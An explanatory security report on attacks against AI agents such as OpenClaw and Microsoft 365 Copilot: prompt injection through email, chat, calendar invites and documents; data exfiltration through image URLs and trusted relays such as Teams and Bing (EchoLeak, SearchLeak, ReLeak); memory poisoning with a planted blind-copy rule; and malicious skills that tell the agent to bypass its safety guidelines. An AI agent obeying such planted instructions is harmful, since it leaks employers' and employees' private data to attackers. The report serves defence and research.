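| Shared document | Permission to edit it, or a plausible reason to send a file | Limits on who can edit, and a reader agent for outside files |
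| Feed or forum | An account that can post, and an agent that reads the posts | Keeping the agent off open feeds |

Email is the easiest route for an attacker, because companies publish addresses so that strangers can write to them. If the owner has connected OpenClaw's Gmail hook, the agent reads incoming messages without anyone opening them. Each message gets a separate session, which keeps its text out of other conversations, but the agent in that session still has its tools and access to files.

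Outsiders have a harder time reaching the agent through chat. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown sender on most chat services receives a pairing code by default, and the message isn't passed to the agent. The agent also takes part only in groups the owner has approved. A few workplace services, however, trust every member of the workspace by default. OpenClaw's threat model rates the remaining risk from hostile messages that get through as critical, because the software detects suspicious patterns but doesn't block them.

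An attacker can also reach an agent through a chat service without addressing it directly. In a hypothetical scenario from Jin and colleagues, an attacker posts an ordinary-looking message in a public Slack channel, with an instruction concealed in special characters. An employee later asks the agent to summarise recent conversations and make a to-do list. The agent reads the attacker's message along with the others, and it could forward the summary to the attacker while producing a normal list. The attacker would only need to be a member of the channel.

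A calendar invitation has a title and a description, and an agent that prepares someone's schedule may read both. Invitations are easy to overlook because people think of them as dates, not text. Ye and colleagues cite research by Nassi and others in which an emailed invitation could let attackers locate the target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

Malicious commands often arrive in documents that somebody asked for. David C gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor who offers a software project documentation with commands disguised as setup instructions. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that images, screenshots and metadata can carry instructions too, so a company can't solve the problem by searching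 only the visible text.

Feeds such as Moltbook, an online community for AI agents, are an unusual case. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that agents there exchange tutorials and operating knowledge. An agent that reads a tutorial to learn a new method is supposed to follow its instructions, so an attacker can write a malicious tutorial in the feed's usual style without disguising it.

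### What the March 2026 experiments measured

Three groups published experiments on OpenClaw itself in March 2026. They measured different things, so their figures can't simply be compared.

Deng and colleagues at Ant Group and Tsinghua University carried out case studies but reported no success rates. In one, the agent retrieved a web page that looked like a security notice and contained an instruction to output "Hello World!" The agent printed the phrase and abandoned the user's task. The phrase was harmless, but the test showed that text on a page could displace the user's request with no further action from the attacker. The assembled script described above came from a different test, in which the attacker instructed the agent directly.

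Shan and colleagues ran 47 hostile scenarios on OpenClaw with each of six models, allowing up to three turns of conversation per scenario, and counted how many scenarios the system blocked. They then repeated the tests with an extra layer that compared tool calls with 35 patterns of risky behaviour and could deny a call or hold it for human approval. In one scenario, an indirect prompt injection, the agent had to summarise a file containing a fake system notice with instructions to send the machine's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, to an outside server.

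| Model | Scenarios blocked | Blocked with the extra layer | Injection hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | Refused |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | Refused |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | Mixed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | Carried out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | Carried out |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | Carried out |

The percentages are weak evidence about prompt injection, because only one of the 47 scenarios tested the indirect kind. Most of the others were direct requests, such as reading a system log or listing network settings, and a model that complies with those may only be doing what its user asked. The figures do show how much OpenClaw depended on the choice of model, since the surrounding software was the same each time. The last column is more relevant to the supplier example. Three models carried out the planted instructions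 even with the extra layer active, but one scenario isn't enough to estimate how often any of them would do so.

A follow-up in April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), tested OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw was relatively weak at the stage where outside input enters the system.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), who both work for the security vendor Trend Micro, ran a much larger test of injection by email in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They used messages from a public Microsoft challenge in which people had tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised mail. They kept 22,899 distinct messages, from 461,640 entries, that had succeeded in the challenge's first phase, and tried them on OpenClaw with GPT-5-mini. The attack worked with 649 of them, or 2.83%. The rate was 1.46% when the agent summarised two emails,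 and 7.13% in one of the harder settings, where it had ten emails and a search function.

Even 2.83% is too high for an inbox that anyone can write to. If each message had an independent 2.83% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 different messages would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be higher for a determined attacker, because the entrants wrote their messages to defeat older models, not GPT-5-mini.

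Cheng and Tsao then retested the 649 successful messages on redesigned agents. In January, Palo Alto Networks had criticised OpenClaw for letting a single agent both read untrusted input and act with high privileges. Cheng and Tsao split these jobs between an agent that read the mail but couldn't send any and another that could send mail but saw only the first agent's summary. Only two of the attacks still worked. When they kept one agent but made it convert each email into a fixed set of fields, 92 worked. None of the attacks worked when they combined the two changes.

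In the combined design, planted material still got into 63.7% of the summaries, but it never led the second agent to send an unauthorised email. Cheng and Tsao attribute this to the loss of the attacker's persuasive wording. Ye and colleagues found something similar in tests with harmful chat requests, where rephrasing their imitation reasoning in a neutral style while keeping the argument cut its success from 61% to 10%. Neither result shows what would happen if attackers wrote their messages to survive a summary. Cheng and Tsao did not test such messages, and they tested only unauthorised email, so their figures don't measure how often a planted message would lead to a shell command.

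## How does company data leave through an agent?

An attacker who takes control of an agent through planted text still has to get the data out. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

### Why three capabilities are enough

Each capability supplies one step of the theft. Untrusted content brings the attacker's instructions into the model's context, the agent's access lets the model fetch the data, and the external channel sends it to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software bug, because reading mail, opening files and sending data are all part of the agent's job.

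The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If an agent reads only text from trusted colleagues, an outsider can't instruct it. An agent that browses strangers' pages but has no access to accounts or files has nothing worth sending. If an agent can read strangers' mail and the payroll file but can't send data out, planted text might make it display the payroll on the employee's screen, where the attacker can't see it.

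Removing a single capability can be hard because one tool may supply several. Willison's example is an official connector between AI agents and GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes that contained some of that code. A tool that fetches web pages supplies two capabilities, because it brings in untrusted text and sends an address to somebody else's server with every request. An agent that can open private files and fetch any web page therefore has all three capabilities, even without an email account.

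The trifecta tests only for data theft, and an agent can do serious harm without an outward channel. Planted text could make it delete a project folder, change a supplier's bank details in the accounts, or give a manager a false summary before a decision. Palo Alto Networks complained that OpenClaw required no approval for destructive operations. The firm also counted "execute commands" as a form of external communication, which blurs the distinction between theft and other harm, because a command that deletes a folder sends no data out. Other harms, such as fraudulent messages from an employee's account, need an outward channel but no private data. A company that applies only Willison's test could miss all of these harms.

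### The ways out

Many of the known routes carry data out inside a web address. Requesting a page sends its address to the server, and servers normally log the requests they receive. An attacker who owns a site can therefore collect any data included in the address, even if no page exists there.

The most direct route is a network command. An agent with a shell can upload a file to an outside server in one line, as programmers routinely do for legitimate reasons. An agent that has no shell but can open web pages can do nearly the same by adding the data to a web address it opens.

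An assistant that only displays answers can leak data through an image or a link. The model writes an answer containing an image whose address includes the data, and the chat window requests that address to show the image, which sends the data to the server hosting it. A link works the same way once somebody clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Q assistant for businesses by no longer displaying links.

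An agent that can send messages or publish posts can leak data directly. Willison imagines an attacker emailing an assistant instructions to forward its owner's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. If the agent puts the data in a public post, the attacker can read it without being listed as a recipient.

The agent can also write the data into a document the attacker can open, such as a planning file shared with an outside contractor. The data never leaves the document service, so a rule about outgoing traffic will not stop the leak.

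The last route is through a service that the company already permits. Some trusted sites will fetch another address on request, for example to show a preview, and an attacker can use them as relays. The attacker may also have an account on the same cloud storage service as the company, and the agent can then send data to the attacker's account without leaving an approved site.

| Route | Must the user click? | What would record it |
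|---|---|---|
| Network command or page request | No | The agent's log of tool calls, and monitoring on the machine or network where the agent runs |
| Image address | No | The company's web traffic logs, though they show the full address only if the company decrypts the traffic |
| Link | Yes, unless a chat program loads previews of links by itself | The same web traffic logs |
| Message or public post | No, unless the software asks for approval | The sent folder, the mail server, or the account's history on the other service |
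| Shared document | No | The document's version history and the service's audit log |
| Permitted service as a relay | Not if an image or a tool starts the request | Company logs show only the permitted service, and the onward request appears in that service's own logs |

It is harder for a company to record an agent's requests when the provider runs the agent on its own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. A crafted email made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address with their contents in it. The paper notes that OpenAI's servers made the request, so it could be absent from both the user's browser and the company's monitoring. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it succeeded every time in repeated controlled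 tests.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined several of these routes. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found the vulnerability. The team is now part of Cato Networks, which also sells security products.

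When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software retrieves material that seems relevant from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and gives it to the model along with the question. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email an employee, and Copilot might retrieve that email with the other material.

The attacker's email first had to pass Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. The researchers phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let the email through. They couldn't know what the employee would ask Copilot, so they divided a long email into sections on everyday subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each section. A question on any of these subjects could bring the email into Copilot's context.

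If the employee asked about time off, for example, the model received internal documents together with the attacker's email, which contained an instruction to put the most sensitive information in the model's context into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from an outsider made the model use data that the outsider had no right to see.

Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting code that many chat programs use. The researchers could now steal data, but only if the employee clicked the link. They replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't in the content security policy of Copilot's page, which lists the sites from which the page can load images.

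Several of Microsoft's own services were on the list. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch an outside address, but only after the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams function did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the data, and the attacker's server logged the request. The email also included an instruction never to mention the email, so that Copilot wouldn't list it as a source.

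EchoLeak is known as a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email up. The attack could take only what was in the model's context, not everything the company stored, but that context still included the conversation so far and any files Copilot had retrieved. Employees could have done little to prevent the attack. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it either, though Ravia goes on to promote Aim's own protective software.

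Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international register of security flaws. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw was fully mitigated, there was no sign that anyone had exploited it, and customers did not need to do anything.

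Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer at once, but it took about four months after the report to do so. During that time, customers were exposed to a flaw they didn't know about and couldn't have fixed themselves.

### Later flaws in managed assistants

Willison observed in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all such leaks, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This protects customers from the known attack, but the model may still follow planted instructions, so the next researcher only has to find another route. Microsoft 365 Copilot had at least two more sets of leaks in 2026.

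Varonis, which sells data-security software, published *SearchLeak* on 15 June 2026. The attack needed one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. The link contained a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt. Copilot searched the employee's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of approved sites, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. In Varonis' example, the stolen data was the subject line of an email containing a security code. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

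On 3 December 2026, the former Aim Labs team disclosed ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved during a legitimate request. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways the data got out, through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, and reports that a documented sandbox block on outbound traffic failed. In the image version, Bing again relayed the data to the attacker, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains.

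Microsoft fixed the three ReLeak attacks between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells products to counter such attacks, but the record supports the complaint. Microsoft had blocked the route through Teams that EchoLeak used to send data out, and within 18 months researchers had found four more ways to extract data from the same assistant.

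Atlassian's AI agent, Rovo, can also leak company data. Many companies keep their task lists and internal documents in Atlassian's programs Jira and Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide found online that contains hidden instructions, then asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. If the user returns to the chat later, it shows the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

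Switching off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation did not stop the attack, because the setting left in place the tool that opens search results. PromptArmor, another security vendor, reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May and published it after more than two months of follow-ups, when Rovo was still vulnerable. A company that wants to remove the outward channel therefore has to test whether it is gone, because a setting may disable less than its name implies.

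Two attacks from August 2026 widened the range further. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes the theft of full chat histories from the chatbot Grok, again without a click. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that a malicious document could give an attacker a live connection to an employee's Copilot session. The attacker could send a prompt, read the answer and use it to decide what valuable data to ask for next, whereas EchoLeak's email had to contain all its instructions in advance.

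All of these cases were demonstrations by researchers, most of whom work for security vendors. The demonstrations show that managed assistants have leaked data in the same ways that personal agents could, but they don't establish that the risk is equal. For instance, an assistant without shell access has fewer ways to send data out.

### Why data loss prevention misses these transfers

Chang and colleagues at Cisco warned that agents can get past traditional data loss prevention (DLP) tools, and the cases above help explain why. These tools inspect data at particular points, such as the mail server, employees' machines and the company's connection to the web. They look for patterns such as card numbers, for passages from documents the company has registered as confidential, and for sensitivity labels on files. They then apply rules about who may send what, and where.

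The sender is usually authorised, because an agent works under its user's account. When a payroll clerk's agent opens the payroll file, data loss prevention (DLP) software records the clerk opening it. The software cannot detect whether the clerk or a stranger's email prompted the action.

The destination may be permitted as well. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser sent the data to Teams and Bing, which a company that uses Microsoft 365 is unlikely to block. An agent could also post the data on a social network that the marketing department uses every day, which is an equally ordinary destination.

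Rules that inspect the content of outgoing data can also miss leaks. A rule for card numbers looks for a run of digits of the right length, but a model can write the digits as words, encode them as letters or spread them over several requests. If planted text tells an agent to describe a confidential merger plan in one sentence, that sentence may give the buyer, the price and the date without repeating any phrase from the original. The file's label protects the new sentence only if the software copies the label to it. A company could set stricter rules, such as blocking every web address that contains a long string of characters, but that would break many legitimate sites.

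Some data leaves without passing through anything the company's software inspects. ShadowLeak's request left from OpenAI's servers. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), Reprompt, an attack by Varonis on the consumer version of Copilot, kept running after the user closed the chat and bypassed the security software that companies install on employees' machines. A company needs records from the supplier to see such transfers.

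DLP still catches undisguised transfers. It can stop an agent from attaching a labelled file to an email to an unknown address, or from pasting a customer list into a web form. It can also recognise many passwords and access tokens by their format if the model hasn't altered them. An image address can hold only a few thousand characters in practice, so sending a whole archive this way would take a great many requests, which could set off an alarm, though a single password would easily fit in one request.

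The tools are more useful before the agent reads the data. If the company has labelled its most sensitive files and the agent respects the labels, the tools can keep those files out of the context, so the model cannot rephrase their contents. This removes private data from the trifecta instead of trying to control what the agent sends out. It requires accurate labels, and employees have to work on sensitive files without the agent's help.

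Security staff can also watch for signs of the attack instead of the data. After SearchLeak, Varonis recommended looking for Copilot search links that contain web-page code or instructions to put data into image URLs. It also advised companies to check whether any site on their approved lists will fetch a URL supplied by a user. This check applies to any egress control, because such a site can pass data to an unapproved server.

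## How does an agent's memory let an attack wait?

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent read the planted text and sent out the data in the same session. An agent with persistent memory can instead save an attacker's instruction in its notes and act on it in a later session, even if the original message is gone and the attacker has done nothing more. This attack is called memory poisoning.

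### What OpenClaw saves and when it reads it back

OpenClaw's default instruction file, *AGENTS.md*, describes the agent's saved files as its "continuity" from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* specifies who should write each kind of record and when the record reaches the model.

| Record | What it holds | Who or what should write it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
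| AGENTS.md | Standing instructions | People only | At the start of every session |
| MEMORY.md and USER.md | Lasting facts, and the user's preferences | The dreaming process, or the agent at the user's request | At the start of a session, unless the software has recorded the file as untrusted |
| Daily notes | Observations and raw material | The agent as it works | When the agent searches for them |
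| Standing intents | Things to do when a certain subject comes up | The agent, through a special tool | When an incoming message matches |

Other files load at the start too. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, and TOOLS.md holds account settings and procedures. According to OpenClaw's memory overview, today's and yesterday's daily notes also load if the user resets the conversation.

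The agent saves some information without being asked. Before the software condenses a long conversation to make room in the context, it runs a silent turn in which the agent saves important points to the daily note. That conversation may include a stranger's email.

The table's third column describes policy more than technical enforcement. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, an agent with file or shell tools can edit MEMORY.md, USER.md and other files in its workspace if its permissions allow it. Any other program with access to the folder can edit them too.

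### Palo Alto Networks' fourth capability

Palo Alto Networks added persistent memory to the lethal trifecta and called it "an accelerant". An attacker can split an instruction into fragments that look harmless on their own. The agent saves each fragment, then combines them into an instruction it can carry out once the right task or tool is available. The firm compared this to a logic bomb, malicious code that stays dormant until some condition is met.

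With memory, the three capabilities needed for data theft no longer have to be present in the same session. A company might let one session read strangers' mail without being able to send any, while a second session sends mail but reads nothing from outside. Each session passes Willison's test on its own. If they share a memory file, however, the first can pass an attacker's instruction to the second, so the company has to apply the test to both sessions together. Memory isn't a fourth requirement, because EchoLeak worked without it. A saved note also can't send anything by itself.

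### A message on Monday, a theft the next week

Suppose that on a Monday a sales employee asks an agent to go through the unread mail and note anything it will need later. Three messages contain ordinary details, such as a project's new code name. In a fourth, an attacker posing as the IT department writes that reports must now be blind-copied to an archive address, which the attacker controls, for audit purposes. The agent saves this rule along with the other facts, and no data leaves the company that day.

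On Tuesday 10 November, the employee asks the agent to send the sales director the usual weekly report. The software starts a new session and loads the memory file. The request doesn't specify a procedure, so the model uses the saved one and adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The director receives a correct report and can't see the extra recipient. The agent may do the same with every later report. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk with invoices, where an agent without memory might leak one, but an agent that has saved the instruction as a preference could leak all future ones.

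A filter that checks each message alone has little to detect, because the 2 November message is a plausible notice about record-keeping and the 10 November message is a genuine request from the employee. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompt-injection detectors on poisoned content. The best one caught 84% of the attacks with more detectable patterns, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that presented a false fact, policy or precedent as ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory poisoning made little overall difference.

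A check on outgoing mail might still catch the unfamiliar address. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ClawGuard, a tool that examines an agent's actions before they run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model, ClawGuard stopped all 30 attacks that added a blind-copy recipient. But 28 of 30 attacks succeeded when the planted rule made the agent also post its updates to a chat channel with an ordinary-looking name.

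Investigators may also struggle to trace the attack. The log for 10 November contains a legitimate request, a memory file and a correctly formed tool call. The message that planted the rule is in the record of a different session, and the employee may have deleted the email. The agent may also have reworded the rule when saving it, in which case a search for the original text would find nothing.

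OpenClaw's own records help only partly. For each memory file, OpenClaw keeps only the latest tracked write, which can point investigators to a later session than the one that caused the problem. It also doesn't fully track changes made through the shell. Yang and colleagues describe how an agent can obey a poisoned note and then save a new note about what it did. Deleting the first note leaves the second in place.

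### What the experiments show

The Monday example closely follows a scenario that Ma and colleagues tested on OpenClaw. In the first session, the agent read the attacker's text in an email, a chat post, a forum answer or a marketplace listing while doing a legitimate task. The researchers then started a new session with only the saved files and gave the agent a harmless request. Across four models, the attack succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5%), including 109 of the 120 trials with a blind-copy rule.

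The email scenario favoured the attacker because the user explicitly asked the agent to update its memory, and the later request required the agent to use what it had saved. But Ma and colleagues found that a saved rule can influence an agent even when nobody asks about it. They put a harmless writing convention into memory, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 unrelated tasks. It never did so without the saved rule, or when the user's request overrode it.

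Dash and colleagues found much lower rates for OpenClaw. They ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another open-source agent, with both using gpt-oss-120b.

| Agent | Attacks that got an instruction into memory | Stored instructions that affected a later session | Both steps, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% | 6% |
| Hermes | 66.67% | 64.70% | 43% |

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes saving more freely and loading its memory into every session, while OpenClaw had to search its memory. That explanation fits OpenClaw's daily notes better than MEMORY.md, which normally loads at the start of a session. The follow-up requests in this test only had to concern a related subject, which may help explain why the OpenClaw figure is far below Ma and colleagues' 77.5%. The test also used one model and often supplied the hostile text directly,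 labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

Yang and colleagues tested five other memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks, planting a piece of text once in each sequence. All five were susceptible. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

These three studies show that a single stored instruction can persist. Fewer experiments address Palo Alto Networks' claim about fragments. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks split into fragments among its 1,227 cases. In its example, an attacker mentions in three separate interactions that a company has two systems for releasing software, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain web address. Only the three statements together lead the agent to the attacker's server. Other cases use a dormant rule, such as one that applies only to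 the end-of-month financial report.

Across all attack types, the ten models produced the attacker's intended result in 55% to 67% of cases. Checks made when a memory was saved worked fairly well against single harmful records but failed much more often against fragments and dormant rules. In some cases, the attacker could write to the agent as a user, which is easier than planting text in a web page or an email.

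Ma and colleagues came closest to Palo Alto Networks' description. They put the blind-copy procedure in one email and the address in another, and the attack succeeded in all 15 trials on an unprotected OpenClaw. Both emails came from the same supposed IT sender, though, and the researchers wrote them to fit together. The experiments therefore support the claim that an agent can combine harmless-looking fragments that an attacker prepared, but they don't show that unrelated notes can turn into an attack by chance.

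The studies also ran the two steps in separate sessions rather than wait a real week between them. The delay probably matters little, because a line in a text file stays there until someone or something changes it. But the line could drop out of the context if MEMORY.md outgrew its size limit, since the software then loads only part of the file.

### Persistence outside the memory files

An attacker can also make lasting changes outside the agent's memory. In February, Microsoft listed new OAuth consents, scheduled runs, altered agent tasks and permanently approved tools as examples. An OAuth consent lets an outside application use someone's account without the password. If an attacker gets the agent to grant one, the application may still be able to read the employee's mail after the company has deleted the agent.

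A scheduled run can repeat a theft every night with nobody present. Permanently approving a tool removes a safeguard, because the agent no longer has to ask before using it. Microsoft listed these changes in its hypothetical attack and gave no success rates. It added that a single injection could also persist if ordinary interactions can change the agent's lasting instructions, such as the system prompts in MITRE's case.

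A company that cleans only the memory files would miss most of these changes. Its investigators also need to check the scheduler, the agent's settings and the list of applications with access to each account.

### Remedies for poisoned memory

By October, OpenClaw's documentation described four labels for where a memory came from: the owner, the agent, untrusted content and the system. Palo Alto Networks' January complaint that OpenClaw stored all memories alike is therefore out of date. Ordinary code assigns the labels, so text doesn't get the owner's label just because it looks like the owner wrote it. The dreaming process can't promote untrusted material into MEMORY.md, and the agent can reach such material only through a search that marks it as untrusted.

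The labels can miss untrusted content that the agent reads from local files. Fetching a web page marks the rest of the agent's turn as untrusted because the fetching tool declares a network source, but a tool that reads local files does not. If another program had saved an email to disk, the agent's notes on it could therefore pass as trustworthy. OpenClaw acknowledges that its checks do not "establish immunity to every poisoning attack", and its documentation supports the design with a worked example but no measured success rate. Ma and colleagues describe a version of OpenClaw that loaded its files without such labels, so their 77.5% figure may overstate the risk in the current version.

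Better evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' defence, ZoneClaw, which keeps outside claims in a separate file that the part of the agent that takes actions never reads. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if the user's policy or existing trusted entries support it. ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent still completed the legitimate task in 458 trials. In one test, the protected agent took 2.26 times as long as the unprotected one. The same researchers designed the attacks and the defence, but two further attacks written with full knowledge of ZoneClaw failed in all 30 trials.

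Recording the source of each claim was not enough by itself. When the researchers kept the source labels but let every claim into trusted memory, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded. Separating the reader from the sender had stopped nearly all of Cheng and Tsao's email attacks, but it helped less against memory attacks because a planted rule could survive intact in the reader's summary. In a test of an adapted version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 of 120 memory attacks succeeded, compared with 97 without a defence.

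OpenClaw's standing intents expire after 90 days by default, and its search halves a note's weight every 30 days. Neither would have prevented the theft on 10 November, which came only eight days after the message. A shorter limit would also delete useful notes. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a selective method that probes the memory for suspicious entries and lets them fade while reinforcing the rest. It reports a good balance between security and usefulness, but that result is not evidence for a fixed expiry date.

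**Review.** Microsoft advises companies to check an agent's saved instructions regularly for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources. OpenClaw's text files make this possible, but a planted rule may be one plausible line among many accurate ones. Reviewers would do better to ask who authorised each rule than to look for odd wording. Once they find the session that planted the rule, they can use an OpenClaw command to delete the memories it traces to that session. The command can miss reworded copies and edits the agent made directly, and OpenClaw warns that an empty result doesn't prove the memory is clean. Neither Microsoft nor OpenClaw gives figures on how often reviewers find a planted rule.

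**Restoring a clean copy.** Microsoft recommends backing up the agent's workspace and rebuilding the installation as soon as the agent behaves abnormally. Investigators don't have to identify the poisoned rule first, but the backup must predate it. Last night's backup may already contain the rule, so the company needs several dated copies. Microsoft gives no test results for this remedy either. The company also has to revoke any new OAuth consents and stolen tokens separately, because restoring the files leaves them valid.

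## What do third-party skills add to the danger?

With a malicious skill, the user chooses to install the attacker's material because it looks useful. In the attacks described so far, the attacker instead planted text where an agent would come across it. Malicious skills are a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through a source they already trust, such as the ClawHub registry.

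### Privileged code and trusted instructions

A skill's folder contains a SKILL.md file and may also contain scripts, settings and reference documents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent first loads only a short description of the skill. If a task seems to match, the agent reads the full instructions and runs the scripts when it needs them. Of the 31,132 skills analysed in the paper, 88.5% had no scripts.

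Microsoft wrote that "installing a skill is basically installing privileged code". A skill's scripts run with the agent's permissions, so a skill described as an image converter can also read the user's documents. Users normally approve a skill once, as a whole. In December 2025, researchers at Cato demonstrated the risk with a "GIF Creator" skill that silently downloaded and ran ransomware.

A skill's instructions are dangerous even without a script. OpenClaw marks fetched web pages as untrusted, but Suwansathit and colleagues found in April that OpenClaw added a skill's text to the context without distinguishing it from the owner's instructions. OpenClaw also didn't check a digital signature, which could have shown whether somebody had altered the skill. An attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't have to trick the model into obeying, because the model is supposed to follow a skill's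 instructions.

### Cisco's test of "What Would Elon Do?"

Chang and colleagues at Cisco tested OpenClaw with a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" Their Skill Scanner reported nine problems in it, two critical and five of high severity. One critical finding was data exfiltration through an instruction to run a network command that sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without the user noticing. The other was an instruction to bypass the assistant's safety guidelines and run the command without asking. The high-severity findings included shell commands embedded in the skill's workflow and a malicious payload referenced in the skill file.

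The nine findings are about the skill, so the scanner would have reported them whichever agent the user ran. The evidence against OpenClaw is that it carried out the instructions, which Cisco called a decisive failure. Chang and colleagues didn't say which model OpenClaw was using, although Shan and colleagues later found that the model made a large difference.

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published the skill as a demonstration. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill was advertised as a way to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, then displayed a message saying it had hacked them harmlessly. O'Reilly also used a script to add about 4,000 false downloads. ClawHub didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person, he told the technology news site The Stack, and the inflated count attracted real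 downloads from developers in seven countries before he ended the experiment.

Cisco's test therefore doesn't show that criminals were attacking OpenClaw users. Chang and colleagues cited the skill's top ranking in the registry when warning about "actors with malicious intentions", but a researcher had put it there. The technical result is still valid, because a criminal could have written the same instructions and kept whatever data arrived. The real downloads may be more worrying, since they show that developers would install a stranger's skill because it looked popular.

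The weakness also wasn't unique to OpenClaw. O'Reilly later described the skill as a demonstration of supply-chain risks in AI coding assistants generally, in text reproduced in ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?*. ClawKit's directory labels the skill "Official Verified". Silverfort, another security vendor, describes in *Hijacking trust* a flaw in how ClawHub handled downloads that also let attackers push a skill to first place.

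### Microsoft's five-step chain

O'Reilly stopped at a harmless message. Microsoft's hypothetical attack shows how a criminal could continue:

1. The attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub and promotes it in community channels, or waits for people to find it by searching.
2. A developer installs it, or the agent does so itself because the skill seems relevant to a task. Some installations let the agent do this without human approval.
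3. The skill gives the attacker access to what the agent has stored, including tokens, settings, transcripts and the instructions that guide its later work.
4. The attacker uses the tokens to act through the normal interfaces of the company's services. This can look like legitimate automation.
5. The attacker makes lasting changes, such as the OAuth consents and scheduled runs described in the previous section.

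The company's best chance to stop the attack is at the second step, before the attacker has obtained anything. Microsoft recommends treating every installation as a decision to run third-party code and requiring a person to approve it. It also advises companies to limit which publishers staff can install from, keep each approved skill at a fixed version and review updates.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

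Chang and colleagues supported their warning with a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, in which 26% of 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. The survey covered skills collected in December 2025 from two community sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, but not ClawHub.

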